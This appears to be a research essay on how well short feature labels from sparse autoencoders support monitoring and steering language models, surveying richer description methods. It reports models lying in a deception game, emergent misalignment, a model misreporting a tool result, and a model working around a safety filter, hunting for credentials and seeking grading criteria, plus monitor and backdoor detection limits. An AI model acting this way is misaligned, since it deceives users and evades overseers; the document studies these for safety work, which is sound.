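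A better description would tell the developer what to expect, though it wouldn't change these numbers. If they knew the feature also fires on debugging tutorials, they could filter those out before acting on an alarm. What happens after a false alarm matters too. Nobody would shut down a model 9,900 times to catch 900 errors, but sending 9,900 passages to a second, more careful check could be reasonable.

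### Deception features that stayed silent

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labelled as related to deception fire when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which some players must hide their team. The model reads an invented record of the first rounds and learns that it is the secret leader of one team. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. If it tells the truth, it will probably lose. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. Each of the 38 models was tested in 2 to 30 trials, and all of them lied at least once.

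The researchers then looked at Gemma, using SAEs and automatic labels that Google had published. During most of the lies, the features for "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive. Of the features they had expected to fire, only one, about secrecy in interactions, did so reliably.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering more than 100 features related to deception. Even with these features at the lowest setting, the model still claimed to be a "Snail" when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool could work.

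The labels seem to suggest something that the features don't do, so I don't think this is evidence that descriptions omit rare functions. "Deception and betrayal" could mean that a feature fires on stories about deception, when the model itself deceives someone, or both. These features may fire only on the stories. For a monitor, that mistake could be more dangerous than an omission, because a developer might take the feature's inactivity as a sign that the model is being honest.

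Lying is a normal move in this game, so the model may process these lies differently from lies to a user who trusts it. The failed steering is also only weak evidence about what the features detect. DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

In a second experiment, they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They compared the average feature activations for responses that made the trade with those for refusals, and the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. They conclude that activations can carry useful information even when labels fail.

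However, the features that differed most in a smaller Llama model were labelled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". These features may only show whether a trade is taking place, which a developer could learn by reading the output.

### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a clearer negative result in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared SAE features with a linear probe for detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to get around a model's refusals. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, using weights learned from labelled examples.

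They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. These were the results:

- **Linear probe:** The AUC was 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones, which is almost perfect.
- **One SAE feature:** Even the best single feature could not fit the training prompts.
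- **About 20 SAE features together:** These fitted the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new ones.

Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations performed about 0.05 worse on the new prompts, but only about 0.002 worse on familiar kinds of prompt.

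Smith and colleagues chose the features by how well they separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, so bad labels can't explain the failure. No single feature matched harmful intent well. Harmful intent may be a loose mixture of many concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. In either case, a developer who searched for a "harmful requests" feature and monitored the best match would miss requests that a probe requiring little compute could catch.

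Short descriptions did help with another part of the project. One of the features that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then noticed that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. They removed this difference and others like it before training the probe, which might otherwise have relied on them. The SAE therefore contributed to the probe's excellent result.

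Simpler methods might have been enough for that too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that methods without SAEs could find similar flaws in datasets. It also reports that combining SAE-based classifiers with ordinary ones did not consistently beat ordinary classifiers alone.

### Concepts that have no feature

If a rare concept has no feature of its own, a search through feature labels won't find it, however good the labels are. Templeton and colleagues suggested that a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might require an SAE with about a billion features. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried an approach that needs less compute. They trained a general SAE further on text about one subject, which they found by searching a large corpus for documents similar to a few examples. For physics, the specialized SAE had features for many more of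 the rare words than an SAE given the same amount of extra training on general text.

They also tested whether such features were useful. A classifier had to tell professors from nurses by reading their biographies, but in its training data all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. It therefore relied heavily on gender. Muhamed and colleagues switched off the features that seemed most responsible and measured accuracy on male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The table shows the accuracy for whichever group did worst:

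| SAE used to remove gender | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | – |
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialized | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The specialized SAE was 12.5 points better at first, but retraining the classifier removed nearly all of its advantage. The researchers also selected the features by their measured effects, without reading any labels. The result supports looking for rarer features, but it gives little evidence of how well people can describe them.

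Part of the reason that SAEs neglect rare concepts is that training minimizes the *average* error. Muhamed and colleagues also tried an objective that gives more weight to the worst errors:

loss = (1/t) · ln(average of e^(t × error))

Suppose nine inputs have an error of 1 and a rare tenth input has an error of 11. The average error is 2, so the rare input seems like a minor problem. With t = 1, the new loss is 8.7, and it approaches 11 as t increases, so an SAE can't achieve a low loss by ignoring the rare input. SAEs trained with this objective captured more of the rare words, and short descriptions predicted their features better. However, the features also fired more broadly, which makes them less suitable for precise control.

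Muhamed and colleagues mention detecting deception as a possible use. Their experiments covered physics, toxic text, children's stories and gender bias, so they do not show whether general SAEs lack features for deception.

Training a larger SAE does not guarantee finding a particular feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* took 22 safety-relevant features from Anthropic's SAE with about a million features, looked for related ones in the SAE with 34 million, and found counterparts for only seven. The 15 without a counterpart included features for betrayal, phishing and secret surveillance. The comparison relied on descriptions, so it could have missed counterparts with unexpected labels. Still, someone who built a monitor around one of these features might not find it again in the next SAE.

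### The features behind emergent misalignment

The best evidence for the third claim comes from OpenAI, although it doesn't quite establish the claim. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) examines a strange result of fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small dataset. After GPT-4o is fine-tuned on insecure code or on bad advice in one area, it also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a version fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme, among other things, when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

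Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in an SAE with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose average activation had increased most.
2. They steered the original model with each feature and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers.
3. They adjusted the steering strength for each of these so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left ten features with the strongest effects.
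4. Only then did they describe the features, by reading examples and using automatic explanations.

The feature with the largest effect became known as the "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model answer like a comically evil character, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave much better.

If the researchers had started by searching labels, they might have found this feature but missed others. The ten also include "first person narrative", "understatement" and "misc. fiction/narration". Nobody looking for dangerous features would choose these labels, although the features can push an assistant towards malicious answers. The connection makes some sense in hindsight, since an assistant that starts writing fiction may adopt a character, but someone who had read only the labels would be unlikely to predict it.

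The toxic persona feature's strongest examples also differ between web text and chatbot conversations. In web text, they are mostly quotations from morally questionable people, such as wartime pilots joking about shooting at mansions. In chatbot conversations, they are jailbreaks and passages that a user has called offensive. An explainer that had seen only the web text might have written "offensive remarks by unpleasant characters", which would be accurate but would leave out the jailbreaks and the feature's effect on the assistant.

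After the researchers looked at both kinds of text, a two-word label worked quite well. They suspected that the feature represented a *character*, and checked this with jailbreaks that tell the model to adopt a persona without rules. The feature's strongest activation on a prompt separated these jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUC of 0.93. This supports both sides of the argument about short descriptions, because a label based on web text alone would have omitted something important, but looking at both kinds of text fixed the problem without making the label longer.

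It is less clear whether the feature's role in chat is a *rare-context* function, because the strongest examples from two datasets don't show what share of its firings each use accounts for. The uses are also closely related, unlike concealing a mistake and discussing computer security.

The feature gave an early warning in some experiments. Its activation increased when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment test still showed 0%. Misaligned answers appeared only when that share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, although that model scored 0% on the main test.

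But someone who monitored only this feature would miss other problems. Amplifying it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, although amplifying a feature for sarcasm and satire did lead to more factual errors. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on data written by humans, some versions gave slightly misaligned answers without much activity in the toxic persona feature. Those answers were often close to incoherent, so they may have had a different cause.

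Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case, because they already knew about the bad behaviour, another model could reliably recognize it, and the fine-tuning was brief. They also tried a more realistic first step, ranking features by how much their activation increased on the fine-tuning data, without using the test questions. The toxic persona feature came 58th, so a person reading down the list would have reached it fairly soon. "First person narrative" wasn't in the top 1,000.

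The main result seems to hold for other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on four models with public weights. Fine-tuning had amplified features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature could make as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and steering could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Web text can therefore contain good clues about a dangerous feature, even if the label doesn't mention the danger.

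### How Anthropic uses labels in practice

In 2025, Anthropic trained a hidden objective into a model and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. They used SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so labels alone don't explain their success. This was a harder test than OpenAI's because the teams did not know what behaviour to look for.

Anthropic also uses features in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on interpretability, and the 2026 cards show how the company treats a feature's label during an investigation.

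In one case in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model claimed that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was trying to deceive the user.

Anthropic then traced which internal features had contributed to the answer. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's output. The deception features fired after the model had written the wrong report, and Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the discrepancy at that point. The labels correctly indicated that deception was relevant, but they were misleading about what caused the false report.

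A label also doesn't specify whose deception a feature is responding to. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes refused to help with legitimate safety research, such as making tests more realistic so that a model wouldn't recognize them as tests. Features for harmful and deceptive behaviour fired on the user's request, before the model had begun its answer. Anthropic therefore interprets their activity as reflecting how the model represented the request, and found no sign of a hidden motive for refusing.

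For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran a monitoring system on transcripts from training. It works as follows:

1. Researchers list worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating. An automated system creates pairs of texts that differ in whether a concept is present, and uses them to find matching features.
2. The system flags a transcript if a feature's highest activation on it is in the top 1% compared with a reference set.
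3. Claude sorts the flagged transcripts into groups and removes those in which the feature fired for an uninteresting reason. For instance, the model may only have been reading about deception, or writing a story about it.
4. Researchers read the most worrying transcripts themselves.

Anthropic's practical answer to the alarm problem is to treat an alarm only as a reason to look more closely, because it expects the features to fire on things outside their labels. The system found a transcript in which a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched a computer for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, a "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature fired as the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete.

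Features can also help researchers find events that are too rare to find quickly by reading transcripts at random. In the Claude Opus 4.6 work, one group of features related to being tested fired for a genuine reason in about one in 1,000 training transcripts. Someone who read 40 random transcripts would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of these cases. Researchers used the features to find several kinds of training task that made the model suspect a test, including some with broken environments. The model usually also stated this suspicion in its output, so a text search might have found many of the same cases.

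A feature's label sometimes adds information that isn't in the text. In one session, a safety filter stopped Claude Mythos Preview from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model removed the setting but left a place for the user to add it later. Features for evasion and secrecy fired, although the text mentioned neither. A tool that translates activations into sentences indicated that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. So a feature labelled "policy violation" may show that a model is getting around a rule, but not that the model thinks this is wrong.

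In these cases, researchers used labels mostly to choose where to look, and relied on further checks to draw conclusions. The labels were short and incomplete, but still useful because they helped researchers choose a few transcripts out of a very large number. They can't help this way with a behaviour that no label mentions, because nobody will look for it.

### When a label hides the direction of an effect

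Claude Mythos Preview also has a feature whose label is good enough for monitoring but misleading for control. In one session, the model needed a password-like credential it didn't have and searched another program's memory for one. The feature, labelled "unsafe and risky code", worked well as a detector because it was most active when the model suggested the most aggressive method.

Anthropic then steered the feature in both directions in this session. Suppressing it reduced the search for credentials, and the model tried to complete the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it also reduced the search, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and only stronger amplification led to refusals.

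Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the idea that it is bad. A small increase makes the model more likely to think of the action, while a large one makes it more likely to refuse. The evidence is suggestive. The ten emotion-related directions most similar to the feature are all for unpleasant, intense emotions, such as disgust and rage, but the highest cosine similarity is only 0.13.

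In this case, the label omits something that affects safety. A developer who turned the feature down to prevent risky actions could also weaken the response that makes the model refuse. It is unclear whether this would happen in ordinary use, because the published example covers one session with an early version of the model.

Anthropic found that the effects of features also changed during training, often enough to make it difficult to explain changes in behaviour by changes in a feature's activation. A description that was accurate for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next, even if the feature still activates on the same text.

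### The experiment that is still missing

A direct test of the third claim would follow one component through all three steps. Researchers could choose a feature with a good description, collect its firings during realistic tasks, and pick out those that don't fit the description. They would then switch the feature off only in those cases and measure whether the model took fewer harmful actions. For comparison, they would do the same in cases that fit the description, and with random features.

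The experiments at OpenAI and Anthropic instead steered the model by adding the feature's direction at every token, including tokens where the feature would normally be inactive. This shows that the feature can affect dangerous behaviour, but not that its natural activations outside its description do so. Existing evidence therefore gives developers a good reason to test features with harmless labels, but no estimate of how often those labels hide a danger.

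Sampling more firings can show that exceptions to a description are rare, but not that they are harmless. If someone reads 3,000 random firings and all of them fit the description, they can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of firings do not. But that 0.1% could include every case in which the model tries to disable a monitor. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods should establish a limit on the influence of the details they discard. They propose borrowing tools from physics, where researchers can often show that small-scale details barely affect large-scale behaviour. This is still a research agenda, and feature descriptions currently come with no such limit.

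## What can replace a single description?

Richer descriptions can recover much of what a single description leaves out, but no existing form recovers all of it. Some cover more of the inputs that activate a component, and others describe one activation at a time. They all take more work than a single description, and several introduce errors.

### Combining concepts into a formula

A logical formula can list several modes and also exclude things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, built such formulas for a network that recognizes scenes in photographs. They used images in which people had marked the areas that show each of 1,105 concepts, such as "water" or "tennis court":

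1. For each neuron, they kept the 0.5% of image positions where it was most active.
2. They compared these positions with the marked area for each concept and scored the match by IoU, the overlap divided by the combined area.
3. They kept the ten best concepts, joined them to further concepts with AND, OR or NOT, and kept the ten best formulas. They repeated this step until the formulas contained up to ten concepts.

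The best single concept for neuron 106 is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reaches 0.17. The formula includes baseball fields and tennis, volleyball and badminton courts, but excludes football fields. The neuron seems to respond to most kinds of sports ground, which would be hard to guess from "bullring" alone.

Average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, which is a real improvement but still a poor match. If the neuron's area and the formula's area are the same size, an IoU of 0.099 means that only 18% of each overlaps with the other.

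A formula can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" seems to list three unrelated concepts, but all three objects have vertical rails, which the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 28 responded to a shared property of this kind, while another 40 (31%) fired for at least some unrelated concepts. Counting the concepts in each formula would not distinguish these two groups.

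Mu and Andreas also studied an older language model that judges whether one sentence contradicts another. One of its neurons fires when the first sentence contains "man" but the second doesn't, and pushes the model towards the answer "contradiction". They could change the model's answers predictably by inserting a few words chosen to activate such neurons. These neurons are in the last hidden layer, so the weights directly show which answer each one supports. A formula for a neuron in an earlier layer would not show how that neuron affects the output.

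Later papers address two limits of the method. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that a search that keeps only the ten best formulas at each step can miss the best one overall. Checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 280 trillion operations. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a model rather than people to mark the concepts, so a user can add a missing concept such as "vertical rails".

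### A formula for each range of activation

The formulas for the image network cover only the strongest activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) sorted each neuron's activations into five ranges with a clustering algorithm and found a three-concept formula for each range. A faster search made this practical by evaluating an average of 129 formulas per neuron instead of about 40,000, which cut the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

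Some neurons respond to different things at different activation strengths. The formulas for neuron 368 include windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. Neuron 455 responds to streets across its whole range, in increasingly specific settings as activation rises. In a manual check of 128 neurons, about 85% had unrelated concepts somewhere in their range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues warn that these judgements are subjective. With fifteen concepts per neuron, there are also more chances for one to be unrelated.

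In the weakest range, 93% of neurons received a generic formula such as "black OR blue OR grey". The researchers ran the same search on untrained networks and got this kind of formula in every range. They therefore treat such formulas as what the search returns when it has found no pattern. A language model that writes descriptions could be checked the same way, by giving it examples from an untrained network and seeing how often it still outputs a clear concept.

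IoU would not have revealed the problem. It averaged 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest, so the least informative formulas had the highest scores. Colours and weak activations each cover a large part of most images, so they overlap a lot even if they are unrelated.

Weak activations that no specific formula describes may still matter to the network. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that masking activations in the lower ranges changed the network's predictions about as much as masking the highest ones. This agrees with Oikarinen and Weng's results, which also come from image networks.

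### Turning examples into a graph

A formula needs a list of concepts, but a graph can be built from the words in a neuron's examples. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, did this for all 18,432 neurons of a small language model:

1. They took examples that strongly activate a neuron and cut each one to the shortest passage that keeps at least half of the activation.
2. They replaced one token at a time with a blank, to find out which tokens the activation depends on.
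3. A second model suggested likely substitutes for the important tokens, and they kept the substitutes that still activated the neuron strongly.
4. They merged the results into a graph in which each path ends at the token where the neuron fires and includes the earlier tokens it needs.

A program can follow these paths through a new text and predict where the neuron will fire. Foote and colleagues built each graph from ten examples and tested it on ten others. They compared it with two simple lookup tables. One remembers every token on which the neuron fired, and the other also requires the same five preceding tokens. The table shows the average F1 scores:

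| Method | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Graph | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Lookup of single tokens | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Lookup with five tokens of context | 0.17 | 0.28 |

The graphs are better than both tables but get much worse in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract concepts that many words can express. All the examples come from the 20 that activate each neuron most strongly, so the scores don't measure performance on weak activations.

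Graphs are good at showing a neuron's separate modes. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on "a fun, over the top". A sentence would have to list all three or blur them together. A sentence is clearly better for another neuron, which fires on any token in a repeated sequence, so its graph contains many unrelated tokens. Foote and colleagues found this neuron by searching for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as the token that activates the neuron. Building all the graphs took about 48 hours on a single modest GPU, or roughly nine seconds per neuron.

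### Writing new examples

The methods so far all start from existing text or images, so they can miss anything that those don't contain. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, trained a language model to write text that activates a given direction. They started with a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, the model they wanted to interpret, and inserted the direction v into its activations at a placeholder token. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and texts. It then practised by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on

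score = the highest cosine similarity between v and the original model's activation on any token of the text

Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model to see whether the feature fires. A written description is harder to verify, because someone has to decide which texts fit it.

In a test on 512 SAE features, the trained model generated eight texts for each feature. For 89% of the features, at least one of these texts activated the feature. For 31%, the best text activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 million tokens, though this advantage would presumably shrink with a larger corpus.

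The model earns no extra reward for finding new modes. Suppose a feature fires at 10 on text about computer security and at 5 when the model is about to conceal a mistake. Text about security will usually earn the higher reward, so training favours writing about security every time. Eight generated texts might then all be strong examples of the mode that a researcher already knew about.

Indirect evidence suggests that this usually happens. By one measure of variety, a set of eight generated texts was equivalent to 2.2 distinct texts, compared with 2.9 for corpus examples. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also had a language model describe features from each kind of example. A second model recognized 38% of new passages on which the feature fired when it used descriptions based on generated texts, and 71% when it used descriptions based on corpus examples. Choosing the most varied generated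 texts did not close the gap. But nobody sorted the texts into modes, so the experiment can't show how often the method finds a mode that the corpus lacks.

The method is more promising for directions that ordinary text rarely activates. The researchers made small modifications to the model so that it wrote certain words after a trigger. In 32 of these modifications, the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins. When given the direction that the modification adds to the model's activations, the inversion model named the hidden output in 85% of its texts, while corpus search rarely found it. The method can therefore reveal a component's effect on the output even when the trigger is unknown.

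Finding the trigger itself was harder. The inversion model named the theme in 69% of its texts, counting only the better of the direction's two signs. When the trigger was a three-digit code, the inversion model never named it, while corpus search did in 5% of cases. Inversion would miss backdoors that depend on an arbitrary code, which are a safety concern.

Even with 64 attempts, 6.5% of the SAE features never fired. Failures were more common for rare features and for those that depend on position. The method failed for 29% of features related to lists and tables but only 0.1% of those about a topic. A language model given corpus examples of the difficult features could write text that activated them, so such text exists. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that a direction alone may not contain enough information about the context a feature needs. If so, other methods that use only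 the direction should also work poorly on the same features.

### Describing one activation at a time

A feature for the Russian language can fire because the text is in Russian, because someone mentions Moscow, or because the model suspects that the user speaks Russian. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can help distinguish these cases, because they describe the model's whole list of activations at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them at Anthropic in three steps:

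1. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and wrote what a model might be thinking about at the end of each one.
2. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, learned to produce these summaries from the target model's activations. A second copy, the reconstructor, learned to predict the activations from the summaries.
3. The two copies then trained together. The verbalizer received a higher reward when the reconstructor could recover the original activations more accurately from its text.

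They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1. The initial summaries reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In a conversation where it switched to Russian, the NLA texts repeatedly suggested that the user's first language was Russian, long before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers then found faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The label "Russian" might have drawn attention to the same tokens, but it would have left out the idea that the user was a non-native English speaker.

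Editing an NLA text can also change what the target model writes. When Claude planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit", researchers changed the text to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model switched its rhyme about half the time, which shows that the texts contain some information it uses. The edit sometimes led to odd sentences.

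An NLA doesn't directly describe a component, however, because nobody can tell which of the features active at a token led to a particular phrase in the text. A researcher who wants to describe one feature could read the NLA texts for a random sample of its firings and look for what they share. But those shared themes might come from other features that often fire with it, so the researcher would still need to test the feature itself.

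This would also take a lot of computation. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the last stage of training took 1.5 days on 16 powerful GPUs. The verbalizer generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts.

### Fluent but false text

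NLA texts often contain false statements about the passage the model has read. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about themes were true, compared with 28% about named people or things and 24% about details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the NLA might name a king the passage doesn't mention. A researcher can easily catch these errors by checking the passage. A false statement about what the model is thinking could look just as convincing, but the researcher would have no passage to check it against.

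The post reports a test of whether accurate reconstruction requires true statements, using NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. For the first stage of training one NLA, Claude was asked to write deliberately false summaries. That NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, but 99.3% of its statements were false. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

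This is strong evidence that a high FVE doesn't make an NLA text trustworthy. The false texts may have scored well because they still contained a few useful facts. Claude almost always quoted the last word of the passage correctly, even when the rest of the text was invented. An NLA trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the end of the passage, still reached an FVE of 0.67.

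But the result probably makes NLAs for current models look worse than they are. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but a much larger share of true statements. The post also found that training can remove some errors. When Claude added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the NLA stopped repeating it after 12% of the reinforcement learning.

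Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read NLA texts for themes and give more weight to statements that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these are more often true. They also tested whether NLA texts reflect a model's belief that it is being tested, which nobody can verify directly. The belief appeared in NLA texts more often when the researchers steered the model towards it, and tended to appear less often when they made the tests more realistic. In seven of 16 evaluations, the NLA texts for more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of the belief even though the model never expressed it. These results support using NLAs to compare transcripts, but they don't show that any single statement is correct.

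### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the assistant's goal?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples, made up of questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activations. Training takes only about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. The oracle can also take a feature's direction as input, although training on descriptions of SAE features gave mixed results.

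The oracles were tested on models that hide information. Some of these models gave hints about a word but had learned never to reveal it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. It matched or beat the best alternative on three of four such tasks.

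Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the oracles often guess wrong and don't express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers can be too vague to test, and the oracles confidently make things up when asked for specifics. Some apparent successes may also come from the oracle inferring the nearby text and answering from that. An oracle that does this for a feature would add little to what a researcher could learn by reading the feature's examples.

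In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suggest that some of the poor results come from how researchers scored the answers. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it nearly always answered "no". But it tended to give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, with an AUC of 0.83. They also improved the training data by asking about later parts of a model's reasoning, which an oracle can't easily guess from the text so far. Their oracles were less vague and made up fewer details, but both problems were still frequent.

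Asking the same question several times helps catch guesses. In one version of the secret-word test, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. When Bauer and colleagues kept an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the kept answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases had one. Out of 1,000 cases, a researcher would get about 183 right answers, 11 wrong answers and no answer for the other 806, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong.

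The question can also suggest an answer. If someone asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. An NLA gets no such hint, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider its texts better evidence when they mention something unexpected. Oracles are more practical once a researcher has a specific question.

### Letting an agent investigate

An agent can propose a description and then choose inputs that might refute it, instead of reading a fixed set of examples. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the agent could try "please stop", "can't stop" and "won't stop". Each result would rule out some descriptions, and the inputs that fail to activate the feature would supply the hard negatives that the usual tests lack. An agent can also steer the component, so the same investigation can cover both its inputs and its effects.

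The main weakness is that an agent has to suspect an exception to look for it. This may be why the agents in *FIND* tended to miss small exceptions. Adding random inputs only partly solves the problem, because random inputs can easily miss a rare exception too.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues observed a related problem when they gave agents a whole model to investigate. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide this. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the general text from the first stage of training. The decisive documents were in that general text, but agents with all the data mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

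Agents with an NLA could find the cause even without any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Describing each component separately would have left the same gap, however good each description was. Investigating a single component is easier, but it takes many model calls, so it suits a few important features better than a whole dictionary.

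### How the forms compare

The table shows whether each form keeps the information a single label tends to lose. "If sampled" means the method can describe such cases only if someone selects them.

| Form | Weak activations | Further modes | Changed contexts | Effects on the output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels (PRISM, NeuronScope) | Mostly no | Yes | If sampled | No | One mode can get several labels, and a rare one can get none |
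| Activation ranges (NeuronLens) | Yes | Only at different strengths | No | No | Needs texts already sorted into classes |
| Weighted concepts (linear explanations) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Predicted effects still match real ones poorly |
| Output descriptions (VocabProj, TokenChange) | No | No | Partly | Yes | Can confuse promoted and suppressed words |
| Logical formulas | Partly | Yes | No | Only near the output | Limited to a list of concepts |
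| Formulas for each range | Yes | Yes | No | No | Weak ranges often get generic formulas |
| Neuron graphs | No | Yes | Partly | No | Lists words where one concept would do |
| Generated examples | No | Rarely | Partly | For some directions | Tends to repeat the strongest mode |
| Investigating agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Misses what the agent doesn't suspect |
| Natural language autoencoders | If sampled | If sampled | Yes | Hints only | False details, and no link to one component |
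| Activation oracles | If sampled | If sampled | Partly | Hints only | Confident guesses |

Combining different forms of summary can make up for some of these weaknesses, as long as they fail for different reasons. Five labels based on the same top-activating examples all miss what those examples leave out. A random sample from each activation range, a steering test and a few generated examples are much less likely to miss the same thing.

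### A record for one feature

Suppose a researcher wants to use a feature labelled "drug doses" to monitor a medical chatbot. The label comes from its 20 strongest examples, such as "20 mg twice a day". The researcher reads 100 random firings from each of three activation ranges and runs some further tests. With invented numbers, the record could look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Short label | Drug doses |
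| Source | Model version, layer, SAE and date; 2,000 firings in 10 million tokens of web text |
| Strong firings (above 6; 15% of the total) | 96% drug doses, 4% unexplained |
| Middle firings (2 to 6; 35%) | 70% drug doses, 25% quantities in recipes, 5% unexplained |
| Weak firings (below 2; 50%) | 10% drug doses, 15% quantities in recipes, 75% unexplained |
| Sensitivity | Fires in 150 of 200 passages with a drug dose; 30 of the 50 misses are about insulin, which has its own feature |
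| Paraphrases | Fires on "two tablets each morning" in only 55 of 100 reworded passages |
| Other contexts | In chatbot conversations, 30 of 100 firings are on questions about overdoses |
| Effect on the output | Promotes "mg" and "daily"; steering at the highest observed activation adds a dose to 40 of 50 neutral texts, compared with 1 of 50 for random features |
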